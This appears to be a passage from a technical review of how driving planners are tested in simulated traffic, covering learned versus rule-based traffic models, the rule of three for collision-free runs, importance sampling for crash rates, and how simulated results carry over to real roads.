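A learned driver model is a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict the next movements of all cars from their recent ones. The simulator then moves the cars as predicted. These drivers can yield, edge around an obstacle or cut in. They also make mistakes that rule-following drivers don't, such as leaving the road.

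Peng and colleagues replaced IDM with a learned model for driving nuPlan's other cars and retested nine planners. The table shows results for five of them on a random set of scenarios and a hard set.

| Planner | Hard set: IDM traffic | Hard set: learned traffic | Random set: IDM traffic | Random set: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
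| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 | 75.9 | 94.3 |

On the hard set, the search-based planner PDM-Closed beats both learned planners when IDM controls the other drivers, but loses to both when a learned model controls them. On the random set, it beats both in either kind of traffic. The hard set consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had scored worst, but this puts it at a disadvantage in both kinds of traffic, so it does not explain the reversal.

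Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic hides how well learned planners interact with other drivers. The planners may also have benefited in learned traffic because both they and the traffic model had learned to imitate recorded drivers. The bottom row supports this explanation. The recorded human drive follows a fixed path and cannot react, so its score mostly reflects how closely the other cars keep to the recording. That score is 17 to 18 points higher in learned traffic, partly because the learned model controls only the cars that interact most with the tested car, while the rest replay the recording. A planner that drives like the recorded human therefore meets traffic much like that in its training data.

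Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners in traffic simulated by SMART, a different learned model, and nearly all scored lower than in IDM traffic. Planners trained by imitation scored lower in simple scenarios, although such planners had scored higher there in Peng and colleagues' study. Rule-based planners scored lower in the harder scenarios. Many planners scored higher in lane changes and turns, and planners trained by driving in simulation and learning from the consequences had the most stable scores. Switching from one learned traffic model to another can evidently affect scores as much as switching from a rule-based model to a learned one.

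One reason may be that the simulation leaves out rare behaviour. SMART assigns a probability to each possible movement, and Hagedorn and colleagues always chose the most probable one to make the traffic repeatable, so a driver with a 5% chance of cutting in never does. This removes more danger in denser traffic, where more nearby drivers might do something unusual.

The same researchers also tested planners in 30 especially difficult lane-change scenarios, ten each at low, medium and high density. The rule-based planners got worse gradually as density rose, while the learned ones failed abruptly beyond a certain density. That density is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per level.

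### When every car runs the tested planner

In the lane-free test by Peridis and colleagues, every other car runs a copy of the tested planner. The totals include every car's mistakes, so they are not comparable with those from a test of a single car. But when two cars are about to collide, either one can prevent it. If each overlooks a danger one time in 100, independently of the other, both overlook it one time in 10,000.

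However, copies of one planner are not independent. In this test, every car's planner assumes that neighbouring cars will hold their speed and direction. Two cars can therefore start moving into the same gap, with neither planner predicting the other car's move. These conflicts become more common as traffic gets denser.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much a planner benefits when the cars around it drive like those it trained with. Their learned planner, PPO, trained by self-play, with one network controlling all the cars at once. They tested PPO and four other planners in eight kinds of traffic, on 1,000 crowded or otherwise difficult scenes. A planner scores zero on a scene if its car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping.

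| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | Learned traffic (SMART) | Replay | Aggressive drivers | Cautious drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 45.1 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| PDM-Closed with PPO as backup | 57.1 | 74.0 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

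PPO scores 14 points more in self-play traffic, where the other cars were trained the same way, than in IDM traffic. The first three planners also gain 5 to 6 points in self-play traffic, so it is easier for every planner, and only about 9 of PPO's 14 points come from familiarity with the other drivers. The same calculation gives about 4 points on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, so familiarity helps more in scenes where cars interact more.

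Cautious drivers were harder than aggressive ones for all five planners, so a researcher who adds aggressive drivers to make a test harder may miss the more difficult case. Among the planners without PPO, excluding SMART, PDM-Closed was affected most in absolute terms, probably because it cannot change lanes and gets stuck behind slow cars.

The other drivers' style also affects how the planners rank. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed beats PPO by 63.9 to 58.1 in IDM traffic but loses by 55.4 to 58.0 among aggressive drivers and by 47.7 to 52.3 among cautious ones. These differences are larger than the spread between PPO's three training seeds. But the aggressive and cautious drivers also learned by self-play, which may favour PPO. The combined planner, which switches to PPO when all of PDM-Closed's options score zero, had a large enough lead to come first in all eight kinds of traffic on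 these scenes.

### A forecast that matches the simulator

A search-based planner can also benefit from knowing the rules that the other drivers follow. Hoel and colleagues' planner predicts traffic with the same program that moves the simulated cars. It does not know each driver's settings, so it compares 500 candidate sets with each car's movements and uses the one that fits best. Its predictions can then be wrong only because of errors in this estimate or a small random variation in the cars' speeds.

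Their safety filter also depends on the simulated drivers behaving as the planner expects. It allows a lane change if the new follower can avoid a collision by braking within a set limit, and the follower does brake because the IDM controls it. A real driver looking at a phone might not. Luo and colleagues also used the same motion model for their tree search and their simulated crowd.

In the merging test by Bouton and colleagues, tree search was the safest planner only when it had an exact model of the other drivers. The search by Peridis and colleagues had no such model. It forecasts that neighbours will hold a constant speed, and it can tolerate errors in this forecast because it replans from their actual positions every quarter of a second. In that time, a neighbour braking at 5 m/s² falls only 0.16 metres behind its predicted position. With the 0.75-second step used by Hoel and colleagues,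 the error would be 1.4 metres. The lane-free planner benefits instead from neighbours that, like it, keep their distance and make way.

Learned planners can also be fitted to a simulator's driver model. A network trained among IDM drivers may learn that the car behind always brakes, even without being given the formula. A fair test has to reveal this kind of fit in both learned and search-based planners.

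### Changing the drivers after tuning

Researchers can do this by tuning every planner in traffic with one driver model, A, then freezing the planners and testing them with another, B. Since B may simply be harder, they also need versions of each planner tuned for B. These invented figures, in collisions per 1,000 vehicle-kilometres, show how to read the result:

| Planner | Traffic A | Traffic B |
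|---|---|---|
| Search with forecast A | 2 | 12 |
| Search with forecast B | 9 | 5 |
| Network trained in A | 6 | 10 |
| Network trained in B | 8 | 7 |

A study that used only model A would report that search has a third as many collisions as the network, but with model B, search has 12 and the network has 10. Search with the correct forecast has 5 collisions in traffic B, so the wrong forecast accounts for 7 of the 12. The driver mismatch accounts for 3 of the network's 10. Real drivers will match neither model exactly, so the results with mismatched drivers are more relevant to real roads.

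Model B should become less like Model A in stages. The first stage could keep the IDM but give drivers shorter time gaps than any used during tuning. Hoel and colleagues' planner might adapt to that, because it estimates each driver's settings. The next stage could add delayed reactions or drivers who sometimes fail to look, neither of which the standard IDM can reproduce at any setting. The last stage could use a learned driver model.

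Traffic density must also stay the same, so researchers should fix the number of cars on the road instead of the inflow, let the traffic settle under the new model before the test begins, and report the average speed.

Earlier studies have already run parts of this test. Distelzweig and colleagues changed the drivers around trained planners, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in three kinds of traffic. Bouton and colleagues changed the search's forecast but kept the traffic the same. The published comparisons of the highway tree searches by Hoel and colleagues and by Peridis and colleagues each use only one driver model. Changing the drivers would require new simulation runs but no retraining of the frozen planners.

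## How safe is a planner that had no simulated collisions?

A planner that had no collisions in simulation can still have a collision rate above zero, even if the simulated drivers never change. With 200 or more iterations, the guided search of Peridis and colleagues had no collisions in five simulated hours at each of the three flows. A planner that averages one collision in ten hours would have none in five hours about 60 per cent of the time.

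### The rule of three

If collisions follow a Poisson distribution, a planner's rate r per kilometre determines its chance of driving n kilometres without one:

probability of no collision = e^(−r·n)

Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero:

r = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

This calculation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, because a planner with any higher collision rate would have at least one collision in more than 95 out of 100 such tests. The true rate could be far lower.

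If every requested car entered the road, the lane-free runs without collisions give these limits:

| Flow (cars per hour) | Distance in five runs (vehicle-km) | Upper limit (collisions per million vehicle-km) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 13,500 | 222 |
| 9,400 | 23,500 | 128 |
| 12,000 | 30,000 | 100 |

The limit depends only on the distance driven, so a search with 200 iterations gets the same limit as one with 1,000 over the same distance, although the second may be much safer.

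The limits are too low if collisions come in clusters, as they may have done with the unguided search. If each mistake causes three collisions on average, the rule of three gives a limit on the rate of mistakes, and the limit on collisions at the highest flow rises to 300 per million vehicle-kilometres. Counting the runs that had a collision, instead of the collisions themselves, avoids this problem but gives a weak result. Five runs without a collision rule out only planners that collide in more than 45 per cent of runs, since a planner that collides in 45 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵) of completing five without a collision.

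Pooling more runs lowers the limit. The guided search had no collisions at four iteration budgets from 200 to 1,000, which together cover 60 runs and 268,000 vehicle-kilometres over the three flows. If all these settings were equally safe, the limit would be 11 collisions per million vehicle-kilometres. But that limit is valid only if the researchers chose the cut-off of 200 iterations before seeing where the collisions stopped, because selecting the collision-free settings afterwards makes any planner look safer than it is.

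### Human drivers as a yardstick

According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, 39,254 people died on American roads that year, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. Together, the two figures imply a total distance of about 3.3 trillion miles, or 5.3 trillion kilometres. The National Safety Council, or NSC, a non-profit organisation, lists NHTSA's crash counts for the same year next to its own, higher estimate, which includes crashes that nobody reported to the police. Dividing each count by the distance gives three possible yardsticks:

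| Crashes counted (US, 2024) | Number | Per million vehicle-km | Collision-free distance needed to match (vehicle-km) | Runs at the highest lane-free flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 0.0068 | 439 million | 73,000 |
| Police-reported | 6.18 million | 1.16 | 2.6 million | 430 |
| All, including unreported | 13.1 million | 2.47 | 1.2 million | 200 |

The limit of 100 at the highest flow is 86 times the rate of police-reported crashes. The planner may be safer than human drivers, but five runs are far too few to show it.

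If a planner were only slightly safer than human drivers, even the right number of runs would usually fail to show that it was safer. A planner with exactly the human collision rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing 2.6 million vehicle-kilometres without a collision. The chance is 22 per cent at half the human rate and 74 per cent at a tenth of it. After a single collision, the distance needed to establish the same upper limit on the collision rate rises from 2.6 to 4.1 million vehicle-kilometres.

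A fair comparison also has to count the same things, and a simulator registers every contact, while drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. If a test follows a single car, the human rate should count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. NHTSA's count of 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes gives 2.1 per million vehicle-kilometres. All of these figures cover every kind of road. Motorways have no crossings or pedestrians and are safer per kilometre, so a highway planner should meet a stricter standard.

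Running guided search 430 times at the highest flow would take more than six months on the researchers' desktop computer. The lane-free cars make about 870,000 decisions per simulated hour, so at 44 milliseconds per decision, the network predictions alone would take nearly 11 hours per run.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far real cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Proving that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). With the 2024 death rate, the rule of three gives about 250 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need eleven and a half years to cover. Measuring the death rate to within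 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same hundred cars almost 370 years.

A simulator can cover such distances without risk to anyone, but the limit from the rule of three applies only to the simulated traffic. Another million collision-free kilometres on the lane-free road would lower that limit without providing evidence about distracted drivers, faulty sensors or cars that do not move over.

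### Making danger common, then weighting it back

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so it contributes little to an estimate of the crash rate. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

If one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and a planner crashes in 5 per cent of dangerous cut-ins and in no others, its true crash rate is 5 per million cut-ins (0.0001 × 0.05). Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million cut-ins to produce 25 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 20 per cent.

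Now make half of the cut-ins dangerous. A test with 1,000 cut-ins then includes about 500 dangerous ones and produces about 25 crashes. The raw crash rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high, because dangerous cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as they should be. Each crash therefore counts as only 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash:

25 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000005

This is again 5 per million, with the same typical error, from 1,000 cut-ins instead of 5 million. In general,

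estimated rate = (1 / n) · sum of p / q over all crashes

where n is the number of simulated situations, p the natural probability of the situation that led to the crash, and q its probability in the test.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied this method to cars that cut in. They note that American drivers had one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles in 2013. The rate in 2024 was almost exactly the same. From 403,581 lane changes recorded in normal driving, mainly around Ann Arbor, Michigan, they selected the roughly 174,000 in which the car behind was closing in. They described each by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap and the time to collision.

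The researchers then changed the probabilities step by step. In each step they simulated 500 lane changes, then made lane changes like those that ended in a crash more likely in the next step. The tested car was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and an automatic emergency braking system based on a 2011 Volvo's. The table gives the distance needed to estimate each rate to within 20 per cent with 80 per cent confidence.

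| Event | Natural driving (miles) | Accelerated test (miles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Much of this saving comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. The recorded cars met a closing lane change only every 7.6 miles, while the simulation covers the few seconds after each one. For conflicts, importance sampling cut the number of lane changes from 5,900 in the natural test to 364 in the accelerated one, a factor of 16. Skipping uneventful driving accounts for the remaining factor of about 170.

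The result covers only frontal crashes after a cut-in, and the car cutting in holds its speed whatever happens behind it. Zhao and colleagues also fitted their probabilities to speed but not to traffic density, so their crash rate is an average over the traffic the recording cars happened to meet. It can't show how risk changes as a road fills up.

### Training the background cars

Feng and colleagues extended the method to continuous driving among many cars. This is harder because a drive's weight is the product of p / q over all its time steps, which can vary enormously. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 14,000. If a test changed every car's behavior at every step, a few drives with huge weights would dominate the average.

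The researchers therefore left nearly all behaviour natural. At a critical moment, only the background car most likely to cause a crash is made more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours low variance in the weighted crash rate. They trained it only on critical moments, because most moments in traffic are harmless and provide no useful training signal. In the basic highway test, this excluded 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

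In that test, a simulated self-driving car covers 400 metres of a two-lane highway per drive. Estimating its crash rate to within 30 per cent would take 190 million drives in natural traffic, but took an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Those 91,000 drives cover 36,000 kilometres, not much more than the total distance driven in the five lane-free runs at the highest flow. For 25-kilometre trips on three lanes, the trained traffic reduced the number of trips needed from 1.7 million to 1,800.

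Feng and colleagues also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. In natural traffic, they would have needed 25 million and 21 million drives.

They describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they would equal those from their simulated natural traffic. They checked this with 234 million drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. The tested car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives with the trained traffic, 20,000 times the rate of 0.16 per million with the natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test, which was limited because 234 million natural drives at this rate contain only about 37 crashes. A bias of 20 per cent could have gone unnoticed,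 and the comparisons for individual types of crash use even fewer crashes.

### When the weights give the wrong answer

The correction is accurate only if its natural probabilities are accurate. If three cut-ins in 10,000 are dangerous instead of the assumed one, the planner in the example has 15 crashes per million cut-ins, but the weighted test still gives 5. Running more simulations makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

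The estimate can also be wrong when a test rarely or never includes the situations in which the planner fails. Suppose the planner also crashes in one of every 200,000 ordinary cut-ins, which doubles its true rate to 10 per million. The accelerated test contains only 500 ordinary cut-ins, so 399 of 400 such tests include no ordinary crash, and their estimates stay near 5 per million. In the remaining test, the ordinary crash has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate above 2,000 per million. The average over all 400 tests is correct, so the method is unbiased, but a researcher who runs one test will almost certainly get about half the true rate. If the test made every cut-in dangerous, even the average would be wrong, because no test would include an ordinary crash. Importance sampling therefore requires that every situation that can naturally lead to a crash has some chance of appearing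 in the test.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this error in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Researchers need a stand-in for the planner, usually a simple driver model, to decide which situations are dangerous before testing it. Yang and colleagues used a very cautious model to design an overtaking test for a less cautious car driven by the IDM. The test hardly ever included some situations where the IDM crashes, because the cautious model would have been safe in them, so the estimated crash rate did not reach the true rate.

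Using three stand-ins with different driving styles solved the problem for all three tested cars, but it reduced the number of drives by much less than the thousandfold reductions in other studies. For the IDM car, the number fell from 123 million to 4.5 million, a factor of 28, and adjusting the mix of stand-ins to the tested car raised the factor to 44. The problem matters for comparing learned with search-based planners because the two may fail in different situations. A test designed around one could miss the other's crashes and make that other planner look safer than it is.

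Feng and colleagues had a similar problem while training their background cars. When the network learned only from traffic it generated, the final test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule instead.

The dangerous behaviour can also be unrealistic. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulated crashes may involve drivers who stay aggressive to the end, make no emergency response or move in physically implausible ways. A real driver who cuts in too closely may brake or swerve back at the last moment. If the simulated driver never does, too many dangerous situations end in a crash. Weighting by how often such situations begin does not correct that.

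### Matching simulated crashes to real ones

Ordinary recordings contain too few crashes to show how often drivers make serious mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds human error to its simulated traffic. At each time step, every driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers repeatedly adjust the probabilities of different errors and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles the real one.

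*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for this traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. It presents the match as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. But the errors were tuned to crash statistics, so a close match was expected. A stronger check would use records from a place or period that played no part in the tuning. The paper also had no real data on density, speed or waiting times to compare with the simulation, so the match doesn't show that simulated crashes rise with density as they do on real roads.

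Liu and colleagues then used importance sampling to test a recent version of Autoware on a simulated urban route with junctions and roundabouts. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. That is about one crash every 330 miles, so a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation could have measured the rate. Importance sampling saves far more simulated driving when a planner is about as safe as a human driver.

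The estimate is also much higher than the earlier one for Autoware at the same test site. The 21 million natural drives in Feng and colleagues' calculation for the urban track imply about 1.4 crashes per million drives. Even if each drive had covered only 100 metres, that would be 23 crashes per million miles, less than a hundredth of the later figure. Both the software and the simulated traffic changed between the two estimates. Running both versions of Autoware in both kinds of traffic would show which change mattered more.

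### Crashes without a natural rate

Researchers who only want to find a planner's weaknesses can skip the weighting. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks by having a car cut in ahead and adding random errors to the car's position as the truck perceived it. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, while the IDM collided in 40 per cent of its episodes. By the rule of three, the planner's true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 670 such cut-ins.

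The researchers then trained two programs to choose position errors that cause collisions. One caused collisions in 95 per cent of 300 episodes, but its errors were very improbable and all followed a similar pattern. The other caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, with more varied and far more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough, but the planner could have prevented the other five. None of these figures shows how often the planner would collide under naturally occurring errors. Warner and colleagues also set the random errors at the largest size a safety requirement would permit, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors.

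Another approach is to make the whole simulation more dangerous. Nuthakki (2025), in *Safety Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning Enabled, Traffic Flow Optimization*, tested a learned controller for traffic lights and speed limits in a simulated city. With realistic driving, collisions were too rare for a statistical comparison, so she allowed a high collision rate, with cars that detect obstacles only a short distance ahead and often can't stop in time. The controller cut collisions between vehicles from 5,082 to 1,046 per ten-minute run, and serious collisions from 424 to 106, averaged over three seeds.

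The cars drove an average of 339 metres without the controller and 1,509 metres with it. If all 879 cars took part, collisions between vehicles fell from 17 to 0.8 per kilometre driven. The rate without the controller is about 15 million times the American rate of police-reported crashes. No weighting can convert it into a real-world crash rate, because every simulated car has the same artificial defect all the time and nobody knows how often real drivers are in that condition.

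Such a test can compare two designs under the same artificial conditions, but the ranking may not hold in natural traffic. Suppose planner A crashes in 1 per cent of sudden cut-ins and 4 per cent of sudden stops ahead, while planner B crashes in 3 per cent of cut-ins and 1 per cent of stops. In a test with equal numbers of both, B is safer, crashing in 2 per cent of events against A's 2.5. If cut-ins are nine times as common as sudden stops on the road, A is safer, with 1.3 per cent against 2.8. Increasing all dangers by the same factor would preserve the ranking, but a defect such as short sight increases some much more than others.

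Some highway tests also unintentionally produce extremely high crash rates. In the densest traffic of its second test, *LA-RL* had about one failure every 2.4 kilometres, assuming a speed of 20 m/s. That is roughly 350,000 times the rate of police-reported crashes. These early failures mainly result from bad starting positions, and nobody has estimated how often cars on real highways get into such positions.

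## What connects simulated results to safety on real highways?

A collision rate from simulated traffic, however exact, applies to a road without rain, debris or sensor errors. How well it predicts the rate on a real highway depends on how much those conditions would change it. The available evidence comes from planners that researchers and companies have moved to other simulators, test tracks and public roads.

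### What the simulated road leaves out

In most highway simulations, the planner reads exact positions and speeds. A real car estimates them from cameras, radar and laser scanners, and the estimates can be wrong, late or missing. If a planner overestimates a neighbouring car's speed by 1 m/s, its forecast of that car's position is off by 1.5 metres at the end of the 1.5-second search used by Peridis and colleagues, and by 15 metres at the end of the 15-second rollouts used by Hoel and colleagues. Looking further ahead therefore makes a search more sensitive to such errors, although frequent replanning corrects some of them. A network trained on exact values may respond badly to positions that jump about from one step to the next. Nobody can tell in advance which planner sensor errors would affect more, so leaving them out could change the planners' ranking as well as their collision rates.

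A simulated car also brakes at the instant its planner decides. In a real car, processing the sensor data, choosing the action and building up brake pressure all take time. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its total delay. At the highest flow on the lane-free road, the gap between cars allows a delay of about 0.8 seconds. The planner decides every quarter of a second, so waiting for its next decision can use up almost a third of that. The same delay would hardly matter on an emptier road, so a simulation that leaves it out underestimates the danger more in dense traffic. Leaving it out also favours planners that need a long time to compute.

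In simple simulators, every car achieves the acceleration its planner commands. Dry asphalt allows braking at about 8 m/s², but packed snow allows only 2 or 3. A car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 90 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s², but needs 180 metres at 2.5 m/s². If a planner calculates a safe distance, like that of Yan and colleagues, that distance no longer protects the car on a slippery road when the calculation assumes dry-road braking. An engineer could correct this by changing one number, whereas a network might need retraining.

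The list of vehicles that a planner receives in these tests does not include a ladder on the road, a row of cones or a police officer holding back traffic. The simulated drivers never text, drink or fall asleep, so the tests leave out those dangers too.

Collision counts also don't measure severity. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph. A planner that brakes late but hard may have many light collisions, while one that swerves may have a few severe ones. The first would then rank worse on collisions but better on injuries.

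Most of these omissions make simulated driving safer than real driving, but bad starting positions, like those in the densest traffic of *LA-RL*, make it more dangerous. So no fixed factor can convert a simulated collision rate into a real one.

### Do real crash rates rise with traffic?

On real motorways, the relation between crash rate and traffic is closer to a U shape. *Relationship between crash rate and hourly traffic flow on interurban motorways* (Martin, 2002) compared crashes with hourly flows on 2,000 kilometres of French motorway over two years. The crash rate per vehicle-kilometre was highest below 400 vehicles per hour and lowest between 1,000 and 1,500. *Relationship Between Volume-to-Capacity Ratios and Accident Rates* (Zhou and Sisiopiku, 1997) found a similar U shape between the crash rate and the share of road capacity in use on a Detroit freeway. Crashes that injured or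 killed someone tended to become less frequent as the road filled.

Crashes at the two ends of the curve probably have different causes. On a nearly empty road at night, some drivers speed, fall asleep or drive drunk, and many crashes involve only one car. In heavy traffic, drivers hit each other, usually at lower speeds.

Simulated highway tests can reproduce only the rising half of this curve. A planner alone on a straight simulated road has nothing to hit, so its collision rate starts near zero. The lane-free test begins at 1,800 cars per hour per lane's width of road, more than the total flow at which the French crash rate was lowest.

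Even in heavy traffic, simulations disagree about how collision rates change with density. With 100 iterations, MCTS with nudging had the same collision rate per kilometre at the lowest and highest lane-free flow, while the standard learned planners in *LA-RL* failed far more often as density rose. The crash curve from real highways can't confirm either result, because it describes human drivers rather than these planners, but it could test the simulated background traffic. If the simulated drivers are meant to behave like people, their crashes should follow that curve as the road fills.

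Curves based on real highway data can mislead because a crash blocks lanes and slows the cars behind it, and in hourly records the resulting congestion can appear to have come before the crash. The same hourly flow can also occur in fast traffic or in a jam, and the two may carry very different risks.

If injuries become rarer as collisions become more frequent, a planner may not cause the most harm at the density where it collides most often. Researchers would need to report impact speeds at each density to find out.

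### From one simulated test to another

A ranking that changes with the simulator is unlikely to hold on the road. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* by comparing two widely used tests of planners that drive in cities using sensor data. NAVSIM takes a moment from a recorded drive, has the planner propose a path for the next four seconds, and scores that path against replayed traffic. Bench2Drive has the planner drive 220 short routes among cars that react to it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

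The researchers collected published scores for 15 planners, eight of which had complete results on both tests. They used rank correlation to measure how well each NAVSIM score predicted the planners' ranking on Bench2Drive. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
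| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, predicted the driving score much less well. Its correlation with the score was −0.36 across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger distance should mean a worse score, but one this weak could easily be due to chance.

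With only eight planners, the correlations are rough. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for progress (correlation 0.90) and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance (0.45). The data therefore do not establish that progress predicts the driving score better than collision avoidance does. Removing a single planner, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for collision avoidance to 0.67. The eight collision scores also lie between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little difference to rank by. Bench2Drive scores vary by about five points when the same planner repeats the test, and some planners ranked next to each other are only two points apart.

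SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its time to collision high, but it came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which brings penalties for driving too slowly. But the driving scores come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so those penalties can't be the direct cause. A breakdown of SafeDrive's failures by type would show what caused the drop.

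Bench2Drive's driving score is also a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that hits one car and finishes the route therefore scores 60, which is higher than the 50 given to a planner that stops halfway without hitting anything.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, produced this effect in CARLA. They tested seven driving programs on a gap between two parked cars, which they narrowed until no vehicle could fit through. At the blocked widths, SimLingo touched the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 points, while the three programs that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Hitting the cars did not always raise the score, since BridgeDrive also made contact in all 12 runs and averaged 36.1. Over all widths, the rule-based program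 had the lowest driving score of the seven. Bulat and colleagues also scored whether each program passed cleanly where it could and stopped where it should, over several kinds of obstacle and traffic. On that measure, the rule-based program scored 0.74 and the best learned program 0.60.

The high correlation between the two overall scores may therefore arise mainly because both tests reward progress. It may also be specific to this group of planners. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work at Waymo, in which errors on recorded data predicted failures in simulated driving within one family of networks but not across families. Search-based and learned planners differ from each other more than those families do.

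### Real cars among virtual ones

A test track adds real brakes, tyres and delays. Liu and colleagues gave the driving system Autoware a simulated driving-licence test before they used a track. The test had 14 scenarios, each with dozens of cases at different levels of risk. They ran every case three times and failed Autoware on a scenario if it collided in any run.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It followed another car safely in all 40 cases, but it failed 14 of the 46 cases in which a car cut in and all 51 in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. The software received the exact positions of everything around it, so sensor errors did not cause these failures. A planner that looks safe when following another car may therefore be unsafe when a car cuts in, and a highway test with few lane changes would miss that.

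In one failed case at a junction, the car had to brake harder than 4.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. It began to brake within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s². The planner may have commanded too little braking, or the system that carries out its commands may have braked less than commanded. A simulator that moves each car exactly as its planner commands can reveal only the planner's error.

The researchers then took two real cars to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 used its own cameras and faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, and the car was going only about 20 mph.

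The other car, a Lincoln with Autoware, drove laps among virtual vehicles. A computer sent the virtual cars' positions to the real car and the real car's position to the traffic simulation. The Lincoln had several kinds of crash with virtual vehicles, as it had in the full simulation. This shows that the failures also occur with a real chassis. It doesn't show how often, because Liu and colleagues ran the laps as a demonstration and report no crash rate. The software still received exact positions.

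The earlier track tests by Feng and colleagues, at Mcity and on a highway track in Ypsilanti, Michigan, also combined a real car with simulated traffic, according to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). In such tests, the simulated traffic still determines how often dangerous situations occur.

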